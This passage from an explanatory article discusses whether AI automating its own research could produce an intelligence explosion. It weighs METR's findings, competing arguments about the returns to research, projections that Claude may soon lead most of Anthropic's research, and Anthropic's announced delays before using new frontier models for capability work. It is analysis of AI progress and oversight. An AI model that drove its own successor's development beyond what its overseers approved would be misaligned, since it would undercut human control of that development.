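Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued with Sayash Kapoor that AI systems for important tasks have to learn from real-world use, which people can expand only slowly when mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars. All three made these arguments before METR reported its findings.

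The findings do not clearly refute either argument. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with much messier ones. Naam estimated the strength of the loop, which cannot be inferred from a faster pace alone. When AI takes over work from people, research speeds up even if r is below 1, because there is suddenly much more labour. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this initial speed-up from what follows once AI does all the work, when progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Anthropic's doubled pace could lead to either outcome.

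Several people who follow the field still found the report alarming. Zvi writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's data on how much of its research Claude leads. Todd projected that Claude would lead most of it by mid-2027 and that automation might be nearly complete by the end of that year. Cotra added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the returns to research.

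Companies can also slow the loop deliberately. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a 30 November essay in which Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon. Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. After training any model that advances the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can verify these delays. Even if Anthropic keeps to it, the 14-day wait would add only about 15% to a cycle with three months of training, so a strong loop would still be fast.
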